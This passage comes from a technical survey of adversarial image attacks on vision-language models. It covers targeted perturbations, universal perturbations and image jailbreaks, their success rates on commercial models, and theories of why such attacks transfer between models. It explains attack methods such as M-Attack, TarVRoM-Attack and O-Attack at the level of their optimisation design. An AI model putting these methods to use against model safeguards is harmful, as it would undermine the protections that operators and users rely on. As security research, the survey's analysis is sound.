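| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Two DINOv2 surrogates did almost as well as CLIP against GPT-4o, so a surrogate doesn't need to have been trained on captions for its adversarial images to transfer. But against Claude 3.7, only the encoders with large patches produced images that succeeded most of the time.

M-Attack's success on Claude 3.5 had also depended mainly on ViT-B/32, but that result didn't show whether the encoder's patch size or its model size was responsible. The new figures suggest it was patch size, because the two DINOv2 encoders are fairly small and still fail on Claude 3.7, just like the large CLIP encoders with the same patch size. It's still unclear why patch size matters. Claude's own encoder may use large patches, or the service may resize or filter images in a way that destroys fine detail.

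Transfer between open encoders also depends on how they were trained. Zhao and colleagues used an encoder that the attack had not used to measure how similar an altered image was to the target. When that encoder was the medium-sized DINOv2, images computed on the other two DINOv2 encoders scored 0.45 and 0.32, while images computed on CLIP encoders scored only 0.11 to 0.24. Some of those CLIP encoders have the same patch size as DINOv2, so patch size isn't the only obstacle to transfer.

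### One perturbation for any photograph

All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for every photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, instead look for a single perturbation δ that makes any photograph resemble a chosen target:

minimise the average of loss( x + δ, r ) over photographs x and surrogates, keeping every value of δ within ε.

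The image jailbreaks in earlier sections were universal in another sense, because one image had to work for many requests.

A universal perturbation can't rely on details specific to one photograph. In one example, FOA-Attack makes a model detect a cat by building on a shadow in the photograph, and the same perturbation fails on another photograph. Optimising a universal perturbation is also unstable if each step picks a photograph, a crop of it and a crop of the target at random.

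Lu and colleagues' method, TarVRoM-Attack, therefore averages over several crops of the target and always includes one around the region where the surrogate's attention is strongest. It again matches clusters by optimal transport, but gives more weight to clusters of the altered image that already resemble part of the target. Because an attacker may have fewer than 20 photographs to train on, the method first learns a starting perturbation from many other targets. Fifty steps from that starting point work about as well as 300 steps from zero, or better.

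On photographs not used in training, TarVRoM-Attack's success rate is 23.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier universal method's on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0. Once an attacker has a universal perturbation, applying it to another photograph takes almost no extra computation, which makes it a more serious threat than an attack that takes a minute or two per image.

### Do newer models resist more?

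Wang and colleagues made the clearest comparison, testing two generations of models from each company on the same 1,000 pairs with the same threshold of 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
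| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

Newer models are not consistently more resistant to these attacks than their predecessors. In tests by Jia and colleagues, IAU-FOA's success rate rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. The success rates of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack changed in the same directions.

Over a longer period, OpenAI's models have replaced Anthropic's as the more resistant to M-Attack. The attack succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-5 and 40% against GPT-6 Astra, while its success rate against Claude rose from 8% on Claude 4.0 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. This change can't explain the reversal, because a stricter or more lenient judge should have shifted both companies' rates in the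 same direction.

Differences in protocol distort comparisons between papers. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-4o 99% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, but 83.9% of the time in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used the stricter threshold and ten times as many pairs. The smaller samples also tend to give higher success rates. When Zhao and colleagues moved from 100 pairs to 1,000, success on GPT-6 Astra fell from 60% to 53% for M-Attack-V2 and from 40% to 28% for M-Attack.

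The same test can give quite different results when a team repeats it. Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2 success rates of 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna in different tables of their paper, apparently with the same settings and 100 pairs each time. A lead of a few points in a sample of this size is therefore very weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on who runs it. M-Attack's developers measured a 42% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.9%. Wang and colleagues used a stricter threshold for success, but this probably explains only part of the gap, since the same change of threshold lowered AnyAttack's rate on Claude 3.5 only from 21% to 5%.

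The results of Jia and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues agree closely. On GPT-5.4, for example, the two teams' success rates for each of M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack differ by at most two percentage points. But the teams share an author, Xiaojun Jia, and use nearly the same protocol. Zhao and colleagues' reruns of FOA-Attack and MPCAttack are a more independent check, although they come from a rival team. With 1,000 pairs and images released by FOA-Attack's developers, FOA-Attack succeeded 36% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 78% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 91% on Grok 4.7. These rates confirm that FOA-Attack transfers, but its average lead over M-Attack on five commercial models was again small, at about three points, and it did worse than M-Attack on GPT-6 Luna.

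In the same tests, SGHA-Attack succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of six commercial models, though it had earlier succeeded around 95% of the time on several open VLMs. Zhao and colleagues had to use the target picture in place of the attack's generated references, which its developers had not released. Still, the result fits the suspicion that the attack's success on open models depended on matched encoders.

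The newer GPT models appeared resistant partly because earlier attacks were limited. With the same five surrogates and budget, IAU-FOA succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol almost twice as often as M-Attack-V2 or MPCAttack.

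## A proposed explanation: shared inputs and differing representations

By 2026, images computed to make a model give a chosen description worked on many commercial models most of the time, while image jailbreaks computed end to end usually failed even on models closely related to the surrogate. To explain the failures, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on an input that models share can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. They treat text as a shared input and an image jailbreak as an attack on the language model's representations.

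### Two networks that compute the same function

The argument starts with a very simple network. It turns an input x into a vector φ(x), its representation, and multiplies that vector by fixed weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Because (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), both networks give the same output for every input, although their internal vectors differ.

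If an attacker changes the input by δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ), so the attack has exactly the same effect on both. Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means that both networks have the same weights.

The most damaging δ of a given length points along w. For that δ, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first is

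R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, R averages zero, and half the time it is negative, so that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its expected size and the chance of a large value are

E|R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) ) and P( |R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −(H − 1)t² / 2 ).

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the expected size of R is about 0.0125, so the effect on the second network is typically about an eightieth of the effect on the first. The probability that |R| is 0.1 or more is at most 2 · e^(−20.5), which is less than three in a billion.

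The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the dimension, but the expected magnitude of the harm falls only as one over the square root of the dimension, so quadrupling the dimension halves it. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly write that the magnitude falls exponentially.

They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The example also assumes that the networks agree on every possible input, including altered ones, so input attacks transfer perfectly. This second simplification matters more for VLMs. Real networks agree mainly on the kind of input they were trained on, and early targeted attacks on classifiers rarely transferred, even though they changed pixels, which are a shared input. The proof shows that attacks on a shared input can transfer, but not how often they will.

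### Classifiers, soft prompts and text suffixes

To test the hypothesis on image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed. All ten reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The team then looked for a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one class to a chosen target class. They added it either to the pixels or to the vectors at one of four internal layers.

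Pixel perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the surrogates but rarely on other networks. The first layer tested was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not diverged much there. Larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the surrogates but didn't improve transfer, and neither did computing the perturbation on up to seven networks.

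The conditions favoured the pixel attacks because all ten networks had the same architecture and training data, and the perturbation budgets were large, ranging from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 64/255, far above the budgets used in the VLM studies.

For language models, the team used soft prompts, each a series of 80 vectors that the attacker places directly before the embeddings of the user's words. The vectors needn't correspond to any text. The team optimised soft prompts to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models with the same vector length. Across eight models from several developers, each soft prompt had almost no effect on any model except the one it was optimised on. The team lists unstable optimisation as a limitation, since results varied widely between random seeds.

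In the third test, the team attacked VLMs through text, using GCG to compute suffixes for the user's request on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and then trying them on 14 others. Success on the other models ranged from 0 to 100%, and was higher when their language model came from the same family as the surrogates'. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the VLMs received no images and so never used their encoders.

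Suffixes act on text and soft prompts on vectors, but soft prompts also give the optimiser much more freedom. A soft prompt of 80 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 327,680 values to adjust, whereas a suffix consists of a few tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The comparison therefore fits the earlier conjecture, that too many degrees of freedom prevent transfer, as well as it fits the new hypothesis. The classifier test is better evidence for the new hypothesis because the optimiser could adjust pixels and internal vectors equally freely.

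### What alignment means

Under this hypothesis, representation attacks can transfer between models whose representations are aligned. To check this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved four checkpoints from each run, giving 13 closely related models including the original. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, often working as well as they did on the surrogate.

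They measured alignment in two ways, using 100 text samples. The first measure is the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same sample. The second is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, K and L record the dot product of every pair of samples' vectors, and

CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) · Tr(LL) ).

CKA is high if the samples that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

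| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost none |

Only the cosine separates the two groups. Some independently developed models have a CKA of 0.99, yet soft prompts don't transfer between them. The two-network example shows why. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so K equals L and CKA is exactly 1, even though an attack on the representation almost never transfers. CKA therefore can't detect the difference that the proof relies on. The printed formula also omits the centring step, so vectors that share a large component can have a high CKA for that reason alone.

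### Perturbing the connector's output

Gupta and colleagues compared how VLMs represent 100 CIFAR-10 images at three points: after the encoder, after the connector and in the language model's last layer. They write in their abstract that image attacks can transfer between VLMs whose representations are sufficiently aligned after the connector, but in their experiments they found no pair of VLMs with similar representations at that point. The representations of VLMs built on the same language model became highly similar only in the last layer.

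The attack that transferred added optimised noise to the vectors that leave the connector, again without changing any pixels. This noise also jailbroke other VLMs. An attacker who can only upload a picture couldn't do this, since it requires inserting vectors into the victim model.

Still, the result helps to show whether the connector or the language model stopped the jailbreak on the two-stage model, which was unclear from the test on more than 40 models. If noise inserted after the connector transfers but pixel changes don't, the connector is the likelier cause.

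This noise transferred although soft prompts hadn't, which is surprising because both attacks add vectors at the language model's input. However, many Prismatic VLMs contain fine-tuned versions of the same language model, so their language models may be as closely aligned as the 13 Llama versions.

### Is an image a shared input?

Every VLM in these tests accepts the same image file, and the attacker changes that file. When the attacker sends it to a second VLM, that model's own encoder and connector compute new vectors from it. Transferring a soft prompt instead involves copying vectors from the first model to the second. Gupta and colleagues regard text as a VLM's real input and compare an image to a brain implant, which alters activity directly. The language model inside a VLM never receives pixels, but the full VLM does take the image as input.

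Dissimilar vectors after the connector can't be the whole reason why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Suppose two VLMs are identical except that the second one's connector rotates all its output vectors and its language model has learned to compensate. The two VLMs then give the same answer to every image, so an image jailbreak transfers perfectly, even though the cosine between their connector outputs may be close to zero. This follows from the first half of the team's proof.

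An explanation that fits better, suggested earlier for the two-stage model, is that two VLMs respond similarly to ordinary pictures but differently to the unusual vectors that a jailbreak image produces. This remains an inference that none of these studies tests directly.

The same reasoning can account for transfer by embedding matching. AttackVLM and its successors bring the altered image x′ close to a reference picture r on the surrogate. They don't need the victim to use the same coordinates, because the victim has its own embedding of r. If the victim's encoder were a rotated copy of the surrogate's, then

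cos( Qφ(x′), Qφ(r) ) = cos( φ(x′), φ(r) ),

since rotations preserve angles. The altered image would match the reference picture equally well on both encoders, and the victim's later layers already know how to describe pictures like r. A fixed change to the surrogate's vectors has no such advantage.

Real encoders are not rotated copies of each other, so this shows only why matching can survive a change of coordinates. An image may match r on the surrogate because of a peculiarity that the victim doesn't share. That seems to have happened often with AttackVLM and much less with M-Attack's random crops. Both attacks change pixels and match embeddings, so the distinction between inputs and representations is consistent with either one transferring but doesn't let us predict which will.

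### Text jailbreaks also depend on similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that the similarity of two models' representations matters for whether text jailbreaks transfer between them, which suggests that sharing an input is not enough. They tested 20 open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a language model judged how harmful and useful the answers were.

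Their similarity measure asks whether two models group the same prompts together. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts with the closest vectors in each model, then calculated

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they also measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. Strength was always a good predictor when the two models were similar, but when they were less similar, it was good for some pairs and poor for others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

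Angell and colleagues also increased the similarity between models by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, mixing in the first model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Training Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B, for example, raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then succeeded more often on the one it had imitated. The same happened with the two other pairs they tried, both for the existing prompts and for new suffixes computed with GCG. This is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, but imitation changes a model's behaviour as well as its representations. The gains in transfer also did not closely follow the gains in similarity during training.

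Rotating one model's vectors would not affect this measure, because every prompt would keep the same neighbours. Soft prompts insert the same vectors into both models, so they need the models to share coordinates, which the cosine measures. Text jailbreaks give both models the same input, and they seem to transfer better when the models group inputs in the same way, even if their coordinates differ. If this also holds for vision encoders, a comparison of neighbours or a properly centred CKA should predict transfer of image attacks better than the cosine does.

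Gupta et al. and Angell et al. both mention the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations. If it is right, attacks might transfer more easily as models grow.

### Agreement on the relevant parts of a picture

*Grounding-Driven Attack*, which presents an untargeted attack, compares encoders directly. It divides transfer into two steps. The altered image must first change the victim encoder's output, and that change must then affect the answer. According to the paper, attacks transfer poorly because models rely on different parts of the same image, so an attack may direct its perturbation at areas that hardly matter to the victim.

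To measure this, the researchers took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and divided the number of patches in both selections by the number in either. The result was 0.112 for LLaVA and its own encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 0.109 for LLaVA and CLIP's ViT-B/16. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.111, so the agreement is no better than chance in either case. A map of the patches most relevant to a caption of the picture agreed somewhat better with LLaVA's, at 0.223.

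The researchers then computed attacks on four encoders and tested them on LLaVA-1.5. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified LLaVA's caption as an implausible description of the original picture. The second attack in the table is the untargeted embedding attack from the Bard study.

| Surrogate encoder | Grounding-Driven Attack | Attack from the Bard study |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, as in LLaVA | 55.4% | 38.4% |
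| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 16.4% |

Success is highest with LLaVA's own encoder and lowest with DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Agreement about relevant patches is almost the same for both CLIP encoders, so it can't explain the difference between the top two rows. A matching encoder evidently helps for another reason, and the simplest is that it computes the same vectors from the same pixels.

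The ranking probably doesn't apply to every attack, since M-Attack-V2 worked well on GPT-4o with only DINOv2 surrogates. The paper also doesn't report how often the judge rejects captions when there is no attack, so DINOv2's low rates on LLaVA may include captions that the judge would have rejected anyway.

Directing the perturbation at relevant patches seems to help. Covering the patches most relevant to the caption damaged LLaVA's descriptions more than covering the same number of random patches. In VT-Attack, an earlier method, the placement of changes had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with relevance, compared with 0.60 in Grounding-Driven Attack. But Grounding-Driven Attack fixes only the average of the pixel limits at 8/255, so relevant areas can change by more than that. With uniform limits, its success rate on LLaVA fell to 48.8%, compared with 46.0% for VT-Attack. Much of its advantage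 may therefore come from larger changes in relevant areas.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Another explanation attributes poor transfer more to the attack's loss than to the victim model. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that matching only an encoder's final output overfits the attack to the surrogate, as SGHA-Attack's developers had also argued. They used CKA on 1,000 photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The most similar layers were not the final ones. Two victims are too few to establish whether CKA predicts attack success, but the finding suggests that a surrogate's other late layers contain information that earlier attacks did not use.

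Their O-Attack therefore matches the target in several late layers. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step (dropout), which makes each surrogate behave like many slightly different ones. The loss, simplified here, favours images that suit all the surrogates and all the random crops about equally:

minimise −(average match) + λ · (variance of the match).

The attack applies this both to the match with the target picture and to a score for how much better the image fits the target's caption than the original's. Using the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded an average of 77.1% of the time on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. An attempt counted as a success if a judge rated the similarity above 0.5. Tests on six of these models measured how much the components contribute.

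| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| New loss on the final layer, pictures only | 59.8% |
| With captions | 60.7% |
| With captions and late image layers | 71.2% |
| With dropout as well (full O-Attack) | 81.4% |

The three intermediate versions' rates on individual models are all whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues tested these versions on fewer images. The change from each version to the next is therefore uncertain, but the overall difference is too large for the smaller sample to matter.

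Both attacks in this comparison used the same surrogates and victims, so encoder similarity can't explain why the success rate doubled. Many earlier failures must have come from losses that overfitted the surrogate. The result also supports the view that independently trained encoders learn many of the same features, because an attack that avoids relying on features peculiar to three CLIP encoders works on most of the commercial models tested. The similarity of those models' encoders to CLIP remains unknown.

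### Differences in goal

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues list three ways that image attacks that transfer differ from the jailbreaks that didn't. Some use images with meaningful content, such as text shown as a picture. Some only make answers more toxic, without overriding the model's refusals in general. Others, including AttackVLM, pursue a specific target instead of trying to make one image work for every request. They say it is unclear which difference is decisive, and suggest that universal jailbreak images may be especially brittle and therefore "more representation-space like".

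That concession weakens the original distinction, because whether an attack counts as an attack on representations now depends partly on its goal. The evidence from BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also suggests that transfer depends on the attack's goal or loss function. Description attacks had nearly equal success rates on these two models, which share an encoder, while exact-output attacks lost most of their effect when transferred from one to the other. Both kinds of attack change pixels, so the distinction between inputs and representations can't explain this difference.

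Attacks with different goals usually also use different losses, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects transfer. Jailbreaks that use meaningful images help to separate them. Their goal is as demanding as that of the jailbreaks that failed to transfer, yet they do transfer, probably because different VLMs have all learned to read text in images. This suggests that jailbreaks are not inherently limited to one model, and that transfer depends less on how demanding the goal is than on whether the image contains something both models have learned to interpret in the same way.
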